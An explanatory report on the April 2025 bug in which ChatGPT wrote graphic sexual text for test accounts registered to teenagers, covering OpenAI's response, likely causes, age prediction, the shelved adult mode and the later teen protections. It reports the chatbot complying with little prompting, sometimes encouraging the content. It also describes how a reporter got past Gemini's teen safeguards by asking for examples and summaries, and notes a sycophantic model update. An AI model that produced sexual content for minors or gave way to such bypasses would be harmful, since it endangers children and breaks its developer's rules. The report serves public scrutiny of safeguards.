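# The April 2025 ChatGPT bug that gave sexual content to accounts registered to minors

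## What did the test find, and how did OpenAI respond?

On 28 April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had written graphic sexual text for test accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI replied that its policies did not allow such responses, blamed a bug and said that it was deploying a fix. Other outlets covered the story within a day, and this account of the test is based on their reports rather than on TechCrunch's article.

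### ChatGPT and its rules in April 2025

ChatGPT is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. The Florida Attorney General (2026) explained in a lawsuit against OpenAI that people reach it through a website or phone app, either free in a limited form or by paid subscription, and use it for tasks from writing computer code to summarising a subject that interests them. It launched in late 2022 and had a hundred million users within two months, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*. By the spring of 2025, Google's analysts estimated that it had 160 million daily users. The figure emerged in an American antitrust trial, and Preston, Lawler and colleagues (2025) reported it for the news site The Verge in *Openai Archive*. The estimate does not separate minors from adults.

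ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge collections of text how to continue a conversation. OpenAI shapes the model's behaviour by training, which adjusts its internal numbers until its replies come closer to what the company wants, but nobody writes the individual replies. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse a certain kind of request and still find that it sometimes complies.

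The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models are meant to behave. The version in force at the time classed erotica, meaning text intended to arouse, as "sensitive" content under rules that OpenAI had relaxed that February, as Nolan noted in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). Readers can check whether a reply conforms to the Model Spec, but the document does not itself stop a reply from reaching the user.

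To open an account, a user had to be at least 13, and anyone under 18 needed a parent's consent, according to Mashable's *OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty* (2025). OpenAI appears to have checked neither condition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), a report by a campaign group, found that ChatGPT did not verify ages or record parental consent. In August 2025, FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* described a sign-up that asked only for a typed birthday. OpenAI had only a declared age, meaning the age implied by the unverified birth date a user enters. According to Nolan, OpenAI was still developing age prediction, in which a model estimates whether a user is under 18, in October 2025.

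Mashable pointed out that a child could get around these rules by entering an earlier year of birth. TechCrunch's testers, however, registered their accounts with minors' ages, so OpenAI already had the information it needed to treat them as minors, and ChatGPT still produced the sexual text. Stricter proof of age at sign-up would not have changed that result.

### The test

TechCrunch wanted to examine OpenAI's guardrails and quickly found that it could obtain erotica, according to Hypertext, a South African technology site. Preston and colleagues report that the testers used a series of accounts with declared ages from 13 to 17 and asked the chatbot, in a few plain words, for sexual talk, which it refused once. Mashable added that ChatGPT had in some cases reportedly encouraged the production of such text, rather than only complying with requests for it. Hypertext reported that at least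 one account that received graphic material belonged to a fictional 13-year-old, the youngest age the sign-up rules allowed.

Nobody appears to have publicly explained the single refusal, and The Verge, Mashable and Hypertext give no reason for it. A safeguard may have worked on that occasion, or something in the wording of the exchange may have prompted the refusal. It may also have been chance, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time. There is no good way to tell which without the conversation itself, so the refusal is not good evidence that ChatGPT had recognised one of the users as a child.

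These outlets also described TechCrunch's test rather than running their own, so their agreement adds little independent support. OpenAI's admission that the responses occurred is stronger evidence, because the company had good reason to dispute the finding if it was wrong.

The testers used a small number of accounts, and the reports don't give the exact number of accounts or conversations. The single refusal suggests that ChatGPT often complied with this kind of request on these accounts, but a rate can't be calculated without those counts. Because the testers were seeking sexual content, their results indicate what a teenager who asked for it would have received, but not whether ChatGPT would have steered a conversation about something else, such as homework, toward it.

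The lack of a comparison with adults matters more for understanding the cause and what repair it needed. No outlet mentions anyone making the same requests from accounts with a declared age of 18 or over. If ChatGPT had refused those requests, the fault would have been specific to minors' accounts, which would be very odd. If it had produced the same text, the more likely explanation would be that ChatGPT had begun writing erotica too readily for all users, and that a declared age under 18 did nothing to prevent this.

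The test also did not measure how many real minors received sexual content. Perhaps 160 million people use ChatGPT each day, so even a rare failure could reach many teenagers, but this does not show that it did. An actual figure would have to come from OpenAI's records, and the statements quoted in the press do not include one.

### Were the testers to blame?

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had just responded to a similar report by attacking its method. On 26 April 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into Meta's chatbots. Nearly a billion people were using Meta's assistant each month, according to a May letter from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The newspaper began the investigation after learning that Meta's own staff were worried about the protection of minors, a concern raised in several departments, according to Nusca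 (2025) in *Meta’s AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual*. Over several months it held hundreds of conversations with Meta's official chatbot and with chatbots that users had created, according to Gülen (2025) in *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users*. It found that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, sometimes in the voices of celebrities. Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenarios "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", as quoted in Startup Daily's *Meta’s celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minor*, but it still tightened its controls. On 29 April, senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejecting the idea of "an innocent oversight" in a letter released by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025). Meta's objection was fair with regard to frequency, because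 months of deliberate probing cannot show what a typical teenager encounters. It was less convincing as a defence of the safeguards, since a teenager who wants sexual content will probe them too.

The complaint about manipulation has even less force against TechCrunch's test, because the testers seem to have needed so little of it. The Atlantic's *Sexting with Gemini* (2025) describes a test of Google's chatbot from the same spring, in which a reporter opened an account for a fictional 13-year-old. Google automatically placed the account in a version of Gemini with extra protections for teenagers, and Gemini refused the first request for sexual talk. The reporter got past the protections by asking for examples and, the next day, for a summary of an erotic passage, after which the chatbot took part in sexual role-play. Google protested that this had taken "specific techniques and multiple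 attempts". With ChatGPT, a direct request was usually enough, according to The Verge.

### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI's response differed from Meta's. The company gave TechCrunch a statement, which Hypertext quotes and attributes to an unnamed spokesperson, and emailed comments to Mashable, which added them to its article on 29 April. The statement and comments overlap heavily, and together they contain an admission, an explanation and a promise.

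OpenAI told Mashable that its policies did not allow "the kind of responses that happened here" and that "they shouldn’t have been shown to users", accepting both that ChatGPT had produced the text and that the text broke the company's rules. It did not suggest that the testers had tricked the system or cite the parental consent requirement in its defense. In the passages quoted, however, OpenAI did not say how long ChatGPT had behaved this way or whether real teenagers had received similar replies.

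OpenAI said its Model Spec restricted erotica to "narrow contexts such as scientific, historical, or news reporting", and that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines". Hypertext noted at the time that the company had not described the bug. In ordinary software, a bug is a mistake in the code that an engineer can find and correct. In a chatbot, the word could refer to a broken filter or a declared age that never reached the model. OpenAI might also have used it for a model that had learned to be too permissive, which is harder to repair because there is no single faulty line of code. The statement does not indicate which of these OpenAI meant.

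The rule OpenAI cited also does not mention age. As the company summarised it, the restriction to scientific, historical or news contexts applied to all users, so the same replies to an adult would have broken it too. Yet Mashable, reporting what OpenAI had told TechCrunch, wrote that the company's policies forbade such responses to users under 18. Both may be true, since a company can have a general restriction and a stricter one for minors. But OpenAI did not explain, as it could have in a sentence, whether the bug had disabled a protection for teenagers or weakened a limit for all users. The public could not tell from the test either, because it included no adult accounts.

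OpenAI's promise to fix the bug was the vaguest part of its response. The company said it was "actively deploying a fix to limit these generations" (a generation is a piece of text that the model produces). Limiting such text is a weaker goal than preventing it, though OpenAI may have chosen the word "limit" only because no developer can guarantee how a language model will behave. As Hypertext observed, OpenAI did not say when the fix would be complete. It also did not say how well the fix would work or give outsiders a way to check.

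The only later reference to the fix that has come to light is a parenthetical remark in The Atlantic's article on Gemini, which said that TechCrunch had "temporarily" been able to obtain erotic content and that OpenAI had "released an update to address the issue". The Atlantic, which disclosed a corporate partnership with OpenAI, did not report whether anyone had tried the requests again. OpenAI very probably did release an update, but the remark does not establish whether it worked.

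The Gemini test shows that a check would have taken little work. A couple of weeks after the first conversations, when Google had added protections, the reporter repeated the opening request from the same account and asked again for the summary of the erotic passage. Gemini declined both. The reporter then opened another account for a 13-year-old, and Gemini refused again. A few messages from two accounts were enough to show that the original approach no longer worked, though not whether harder attempts would fail.

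No comparable repeat of TechCrunch's test is known. In the closest known test, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate also registered ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds in 2025 and held conversations of up to two hours using a set list of 20 prompts. Posing as three teenagers, they asked about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, so the results don't show whether the sexual content had stopped. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained what the bug was.

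## Did the looser content rules of February 2025 cause it?

OpenAI had rewritten its rules on sexual content less than eleven weeks before TechCrunch published its findings, and Mashable suggested the new rules might have played a part. The rules did not allow ChatGPT to produce graphic sexual text in ordinary conversations with users of any age. But they do seem to have allowed material closer to it, at a time when OpenAI was also trying to make ChatGPT refuse less. The February changes may well have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did, and other explanations fit the timing at least as well.

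### The rules from May 2024 to April 2025

On 8 May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), which contained a rule against "not safe for work" content. The rule covered anything unsuitable for a conversation in a professional setting, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. Neither users nor developers (who build their own products on OpenAI's models) could override it. In a note below the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts". OpenAI was therefore considering an exception for adults nine months before the February revision.

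A new rule in the Model Spec does not change ChatGPT by itself. OpenAI explained in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the document would guide the staff who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's replies and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI had not yet used the first version in this way, although it had trained models on some of the older guidance behind it. New wording may therefore take time to affect what users see, and a model can also change before OpenAI publishes the matching rule.

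On 12 February 2025 OpenAI replaced the first version of its Model Spec with a much longer one. In its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to "intellectual freedom" and said the new text covered every reason its models should refuse a request. The German technology site Heise observed in *Model Specs* that developers and users now apparently had the final say more often. But OpenAI gave the rule on erotica "Platform" authority, the highest level in the document, so neither developers nor users could override it.

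In the same week, OpenAI removed most of the orange warning boxes that ChatGPT attached to messages that might break its content policy. Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasn't changed* mentions a user who said their chat had disappeared because it contained a swear word. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour at OpenAI, announced the removal and asked users for other cases of "gratuitous / unexplainable denials". Joanne Jang, who led the model behaviour team, asked users whether ChatGPT had ever refused them for no good reason. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that people should be able to use it as they see fit within legal and ethical limits, according to *OpenAI Removes Content Warnings from ChatGPT to Reduce Denials*.

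OpenAI (2025) replaced the February text on 11 April, before TechCrunch's report appeared, but the rule on erotica, the exceptions and the worked examples stayed the same. There is no sign of another revision in the last two weeks of April. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no further revision until September 2025, though they are incomplete, since they also leave out the February and April versions.

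### What the text allowed

The version that OpenAI (2025) published in February sorted unwanted content into three classes. "Prohibited" content, which a model should never produce, included only sexual content involving minors. This class covered text that depicted minors, regardless of who read it, so a teenager's request for erotica about adults did not fall under it. "Restricted" content included instructions for making weapons and private details about individuals. A model could handle this material only if the user supplied it and wanted it translated, summarised or otherwise reworked.

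Erotica and gore belonged to the third class, "sensitive" content. Here too a model could rework text the user had supplied, but it could also write new material where the context justified it. By default, the assistant was not to generate erotica unless the context was "scientific, historical, news, creative" or otherwise suitable.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with a user who asks for a steamy story about two people on a train. The 2024 version used the same request and showed two replies, a refusal and the opening of a story. Because the rule then covered erotica in general, the refusal was presumably the only acceptable reply. The February 2025 version allowed either a refusal or a story that stops short of explicit detail, while an explicit story remained a violation. If the 2024 version did require a refusal, the revision loosened the rule by letting ChatGPT write some scenes it previously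 had to decline. But both versions prohibited the graphic text in TechCrunch's test.

The example also makes the word "creative" hard to interpret. A request for a short story is clearly a creative context, yet OpenAI marked the explicit version as a violation. Presumably the exception requires something more, such as a serious novel in which a sexual scene has a purpose, but the text does not include this requirement. People judging replies for training would have had to guess where the exception began, and they could reasonably have disagreed.

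The press also disagreed about how much had changed. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'* (2025), called the revision a notable shift that allowed erotica in appropriate contexts. Eight months later, when OpenAI's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would soon permit erotica for adults, Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) described the ban as dating from the service's early days. Semafor's account is closer to the text for ordinary conversations, because the revision allowed erotica only in certain contexts.

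The erotica rule applies whatever the user's age, so the output would have broken it on an adult's account too. OpenAI mentioned age only in a comment below the rule, where it said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts" after many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". In April 2025 this was still a plan. OpenAI's usage policies did prohibit building AI tools for minors that include sexual content, according to Ars Technica. That rule covers what developers may build, not how ChatGPT should answer a 13-year-old.

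OpenAI's statement in April also made the rule sound stricter than it was. It listed scientific, historical and news reporting contexts as permitted, in the same order as the original rule, but left out the next item, "creative". The statement introduced the list with "such as", so it was not false, and a spokesperson may have just been shortening a long sentence. But the creative exception was the most relevant one for a chatbot that writes fiction on request, and a reader of the statement would not have learned that the rules left room for steamy stories without explicit detail.

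### Does the timing point to February?

The best evidence for a link comes from February. Within days of the revision, according to Ars Technica, Reddit users found that ChatGPT's filters had relaxed, and some obtained explicit sexual or violent scenes without a warning. If they were right, ChatGPT was already breaking the general rule on unrelated accounts two months before TechCrunch's test. OpenAI's staff were meanwhile collecting examples of needless refusals. Training a model to refuse less usually produces some unwanted replies, because the model has to infer from examples which refusals were needless.

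These reports were informal, however, and came very soon after the rules changed. The release notes list updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 29 January and 27 March 2025, but none in between. Unless OpenAI made an unlisted change, the Reddit users were talking to a model older than the published rule. OpenAI could have trained that model on a draft of the rule. Or users may have noticed that the orange boxes were gone and thought the replies had changed.

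Some users were also getting sexual replies before the revision. InsideHook's article on the new rules mentioned a recent New York Times profile by Kashmir Hill of a woman in love with a chatbot. The woman had found an online community that shared methods for getting such replies. TechCrunch's testers later needed mostly just a direct request, so the limit may have weakened in between.

Removing the orange warning boxes is unlikely to have caused the bug. A spokesperson told Mashable that the removal was unrelated to the new Model Spec and had no effect on the model's responses, and that OpenAI would continue to show warnings in certain cases. This was the company's own account, but it is plausible because a warning box tells the user that a message may break the rules, and OpenAI could remove it without changing the model that writes the reply. Since some warnings remained, OpenAI must have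 kept some way of detecting the messages that triggered them.

Mashable suggested that the February rules might have made it easier for "underage users pretending to be adults" to obtain sexual responses, but TechCrunch's accounts were registered with ages under 18. Looser rules for everyone could still have affected those accounts, but only if ChatGPT did not restrict its replies based on the registered age.

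OpenAI updated GPT-4o twice more before the report came out, on 27 March and 25 April. According to the release notes, the first update made the model better at following instructions, and early testers found it better at understanding what users implied, especially in creative tasks. The second made it "more proactive" in guiding conversations. OpenAI withdrew the second update on 29 April because the model had become too agreeable, or sycophantic. An overly agreeable model might well comply with a request that it should refuse, and might also encourage the user, as ChatGPT reportedly did in some of the test conversations. However, OpenAI did not connect the withdrawal with the sexual content, and Mashable's report does not give the dates of the conversations or the model that answered. If the testers finished before 25 April, the second update could not have caused the sexual content they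 received.

### Three possible faults

How much the February rules matter depends on which fault lay behind the word "bug".

Training may have weakened the general rule, and this is the possible fault for which the February revision would be most to blame. If the people judging replies began to reward suggestive stories they had once rejected, the model could have learned to accept sexual requests without learning where to stop. A graded limit like this is probably harder to teach than a flat refusal. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, a June 2025 study of four language models, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same refusal to everything from planning a romantic date to explicit scenarios, while GPT-4o adjusted its reply to the request. The limit can also change from one model to the next. In December 2025, OpenAI reported in the safety document for its GPT-5.2 models that one of them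 generally refused fewer requests for sexualised text.

To test whether training caused the bug, someone would have to send the same requests to versions of GPT-4o from before and after each update. OpenAI's programming interface for developers does not use a ChatGPT user's birth date, so running the test there could separate the model's behavior from the effect of account settings. If the January version refused and the March version complied, training would be the likely cause. The date of the change would also help show whether the new rules or a later update was responsible.

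A failed filter is the explanation that best fits the ordinary meaning of "bug". Besides training its models, OpenAI runs classifiers, which are separate programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden kinds. In an October 2025 document on child safety, OpenAI says they assess text, images and audio in real time. The April Model Spec also mentions blocking some requests "at a system level" and places such measures outside its scope. A mistake in a filter's code or settings could have disabled it whatever the Model Spec said that month, and engineers could have fixed it quickly. Older versions of the model might then have produced the same text whenever the filter was off. OpenAI could tell from its logs whether the classifier had checked the replies and how it had labelled them. The February rules would matter only if OpenAI had deliberately loosened the filter to match them.

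The age a user declared may also never have affected ChatGPT's replies. In a September 2025 announcement about age prediction, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's response to a 15-year-old "should look different" from its response to an adult, and that it was building toward a system to tell the two apart. By January 2026, teenagers who gave their age at sign-up automatically received extra safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Neither announcement gives the date those safeguards began. If they did not exist in April 2025, ChatGPT had no protection for declared minors that could break, and a missing protection is not usually called a bug.

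However, an ignored birth date cannot explain the episode alone. It would only have led ChatGPT to treat a 13-year-old as an adult, and under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse adults too. Either the general rule had also failed, through training or a filter, or OpenAI was in practice allowing adults more than its published rules did. In the GPT-5.2 document, OpenAI said that the drop in refusals did not materially affect users it knew to be minors, because other safeguards covered them. Similar safeguards, if working in April 2025, should have protected TechCrunch's test accounts even if the general rule had weakened.

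Sending the same requests from adult accounts would have helped identify the fault mainly if someone had done so both before and after the fix. Under any of these three faults, an adult might have received the same text as a minor on 28 April. If OpenAI had then restored the general rule, ChatGPT would have begun refusing adults too, whereas a new age check would have changed the replies only for minors. Outsiders can no longer make that comparison, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company's record of what it changed in the last days of April 2025 would probably identify the fault faster than any new test.

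## How does ChatGPT now decide who is a minor?

An age gate is any system that makes access to content depend on the user's age. It has to determine the user's age and then apply the right restrictions. In TechCrunch's test, ChatGPT failed to apply the restrictions, even though the accounts were registered to minors. Age prediction, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, helps only with determining age. It can catch a 14-year-old who enters a false year of birth, but it provides no extra protection if the year entered is correct.

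OpenAI now automatically puts users into the teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its August 2026 *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It would put accounts like TechCrunch's there based on their birth dates alone, and their users' safety would then depend on what the teen version refuses.

### How age prediction works

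OpenAI introduced age prediction after families sued it, saying ChatGPT had harmed their children, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. When OpenAI announced the plan on 16 September 2025, it warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". It said parental controls would be the most reliable tool for families in the meantime.

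OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union due to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI, the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in autumn 2026, also mentions the general topics a user talks about.

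OpenAI has not explained how each signal bears on age, though some of the links are easy to guess. A user who asks about algebra homework every afternoon and is inactive during school hours looks like a teenager, but a private tutor might show the same pattern. An account shared by a family would mix the habits of several people. The model has to combine such signals, and it can only estimate how likely a user is to be a minor.

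If a later prediction suggests that an adult's account belongs to a minor, OpenAI moves the account into the teen version, emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age. The user can ignore the prompt and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections, unless OpenAI sends a separate notice requiring verification.

New accounts are hard to classify because they have no history. If a teenager signs up with a false birth date, the only information about their age is wrong. OpenAI says that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, this would put every new user into the teen version until there was enough information to estimate their age. OpenAI probably does not go that far, since its help page describes accounts that start in the adult version and move later. The default's value depends largely on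 how confident OpenAI must be before it treats someone as an adult, and it does not appear to have published that threshold.

### Age verification and its privacy cost

An adult misclassified by the model as a teenager can return to the adult version by verifying their age. The user starts the process in the account settings, and an outside company, Persona, carries out the check. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If the user submits an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

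OpenAI says it receives either a birth date or "an age prediction" from Persona. A selfie on its own does not reveal a date of birth, so the selfie check seems to replace an estimate based on habits with one based on a face. The face-based estimate may well be more accurate, but 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds often look alike.

In January OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. But according to the help page, verification is now available only to some accounts, although adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the teen version.

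Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI says it never receives either. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults the system had wrongly tagged as teenagers, who worried that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy.

When OpenAI announced the plan, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that asking for an identity document was "a privacy compromise for adults" but called it "a worthy tradeoff". He wrote that OpenAI puts minors' safety ahead of privacy and freedom because minors need significant protection from a new and powerful technology. To apply stricter rules to teenagers, the company first has to distinguish them from adults.

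In the same essay, Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of legal protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Age prediction fits awkwardly with this view because it draws on what both adults and children talk about, and when. Adults who want OpenAI to stop predicting their age must verify it with Persona, if their account offers the option. This intrudes on privacy, but demanding documents from every user would intrude on far more people.

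### Missed minors and misclassified adults

Age prediction can mistake an adult for a minor or a minor for an adult. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT's 'Adult Mode' Shifts Toward Better AI Accountability* noted that misclassifying minors could expose OpenAI to legal consequences, while misclassifying adults could frustrate users who already found ChatGPT too restrictive. OpenAI is also more likely to hear about its errors with adults, because an adult given the teen version has a reason to complain and a teenager given the adult version may not.

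With any given model, OpenAI can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. Suppose the model scores each account from 0 to 100, with higher scores for accounts more likely to belong to minors, and OpenAI treats every account above 50 as a minor's. A 17-year-old with the habits of an office worker might score 35 and get the adult version. Lowering the cutoff to 30 would catch that teenager, but it would also catch every adult who scores between 30 and 50. To reduce both errors, OpenAI would need a better model or more information about its users.

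The most specific public figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, whose report other outlets summarised in March 2026. At one point, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system was classing about 12% of minors as adults. The newspaper also reported that around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Together, the two figures give

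0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors treated as adults.

This number is only illustrative, because OpenAI places users who declare an age under 18 in the teen version whatever the model predicts. The model's errors therefore matter for minors who have claimed to be adults. If half of the 100 million had given their real ages and the model missed 12% of the rest, it would miss 6 million minors. But it may miss more than 12% of minors who lie about their age, because their false stated age is one of its signals. OpenAI has not published the share of minors who lie about their age or the error rate for that group.

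The figure may also be out of date. OpenAI said in March that it was still working on accuracy, and it does not appear to have released a newer one. A minor misclassified as an adult does not automatically receive erotica, because ChatGPT restricts it for adults too.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The second claim is surely right, but the first is hard to judge without knowing which standard OpenAI meant and how many adults the system misclassified. The number of misclassified adults matters because a company could reduce the 12% to zero by treating everyone as a child.

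Even a low error rate would misclassify many adults, because they far outnumber minors. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. If about 100 million of them were minors, misclassifying 1% of the adults would affect 11 million people, almost as many as the 12 million in the example above. OpenAI therefore has a strong commercial reason not to set the cutoff too low, even though its stated policy is to favour caution.

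The Financial Times separately reported an error rate of more than 10%, but what this measured is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) took it to mean that the system could misclassify about one in ten users. Among 1.2 billion people, that would be 120 million errors, more than the reported number of minors on ChatGPT. The Financial Times's sources may instead have been describing the same error about minors that The Wall Street Journal reported.

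### Adult mode

These error rates attracted attention because OpenAI planned to use age prediction for adult mode, which would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced the plan on X in October 2025, with a launch due that December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman had not warned OpenAI's staff, and the post appeared hours after the company introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI.

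Critics of the plan included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the plan to film ratings, which restrict what children can watch but leave adults free to choose.

This argument has considerable merit. Adults can already buy erotic fiction in a bookshop. A company that cannot tell adults from children has to give everyone the same rules, which will be too strict for adults or too loose for children. Separating the two groups lets it be stricter with teenagers and more permissive with adults. In the September essay, Altman also applied the principle to a harder case, an adult who wants help with a story that depicts a suicide. He thought ChatGPT should help the adult but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative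 writing.

Film ratings, however, rely on cinema staff who can see the customer, and viewers can't have a conversation with a film. Both differences mattered to OpenAI's advisers. When the company briefed its eight-member council in January 2026, the members unanimously objected that minors would find ways in and that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Better age checks would have answered the objection about minors but not the one about dependence, which also applies to adults.

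OpenAI could have made the age check much stricter by requiring an identity document from anyone who wanted erotica. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that Altman's announcement promised erotica to users whose age OpenAI had verified. Yet The Next Web reported that OpenAI relied on predicting users' ages rather than on hard identity checks. If so, the company was using a method it knew to be fallible to restrict the content where mistaking a minor for an adult would matter most. Requiring documents would also have had a drawback, because many adults would hesitate to show a passport before asking for erotica.

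Staff also worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships, according to The Decoder. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechRadar summarised. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister called "absolutely false". Another senior employee told the Financial Times they had left over the plan.

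According to The Next Web, the engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content and found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about illegal acts, which the engineers struggled to filter out. These difficulties make training a somewhat more plausible cause of the April 2025 bug, although the bug appeared in an older model.

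OpenAI first moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March. In a 9 March statement quoted by Futurism, the company said it had more important work to do for more users, but that "we still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults". On 26 March it confirmed that adult mode was on hold indefinitely, as the news agency AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product.

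Age prediction was probably not the only obstacle, or even the main one, because investors also had concerns that more accurate age estimates would not have removed. Some doubted that a product with "relatively small upside" was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation, according to The Next Web. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that investors were alarmed when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated illegal sexual images of children.

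Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026. That month, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that adults who asked ChatGPT for erotica still met restrictions. There is no sign that OpenAI has revived the plan since. It still uses age prediction, now mainly to find teenagers who have not declared their age and move them into the teen version.

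## What are teenagers' accounts now refused, and does it work?

Once OpenAI classes a user as a minor, by declared or predicted age, its rules require ChatGPT to refuse romantic and sexual role-play, even when it is not explicit. When outside testers tried explicit sexual role-play on teenagers' accounts between July and September 2026, ChatGPT refused it. Several other protections that OpenAI advertised for those accounts did much worse.

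### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles, a section on users aged 13 to 17, to its Model Spec on 18 December 2025. It had first shared them with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to avoid both talking down to teenagers and treating them as adults, and to set clear expectations.

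Under the Principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play, graphic or explicit content, and subjects such as self-harm, drugs and eating disorders. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the December text bars ChatGPT from speaking in the first person as a character in romantic or sexual role-play with teenagers, even when the request is fictional, historical or educational.

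The February 2025 rule on erotica applied to all ages. It made exceptions for some of those contexts and let ChatGPT write suggestive stories without explicit detail. A teenager can no longer use such a context to get role-play, and ChatGPT can refuse the scene even if it is not explicit. A romance told in the third person is not role-play, so the separate limit on explicit content would have to cover it.

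Even without the Principles, the older rule prohibited the graphic text in TechCrunch's test. The Principles are mainly useful because they separate the limit for teenagers from the limit for adults. If OpenAI ever revives adult mode, it can loosen the adult limit without changing the one for teenagers.

Some of these protections are older than the Principles. In October 2025 OpenAI described a "more protected version" of ChatGPT for users it identified as under 18, with less sexual, romantic and violent role-play. Like the rest of the Model Spec, the Principles describe what OpenAI calls "our intended model behavior", and a model can fail to follow them, as ChatGPT failed to follow the general rule in April 2025.

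### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for all users it classes as minors. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), these users do not need a new account, and OpenAI expected to reach all of them within two weeks. The product is a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI switches on for their accounts, rather than a separate app or model. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

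With the launch, OpenAI also tightened the Under-18 Principles, writing that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These limits cover much more than erotica. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). A friendly remark that is harmless in one reply might matter more to a lonely 14-year-old who reads hundreds of them.

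Parental controls are optional, and both the parent and the teenager must agree to link their accounts. A linked parent can set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice mode and restrict image generation. OpenAI also alerts linked parents when it detects signs of a serious risk such as self-harm, and in August it announced similar alerts for eating disorders. Its head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said that employees review all flagged content first and aim to notify parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

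The limits on sexual content also apply to teenagers' accounts that aren't linked to a parent's, which matters because many parents will never set up the controls.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about enforcement

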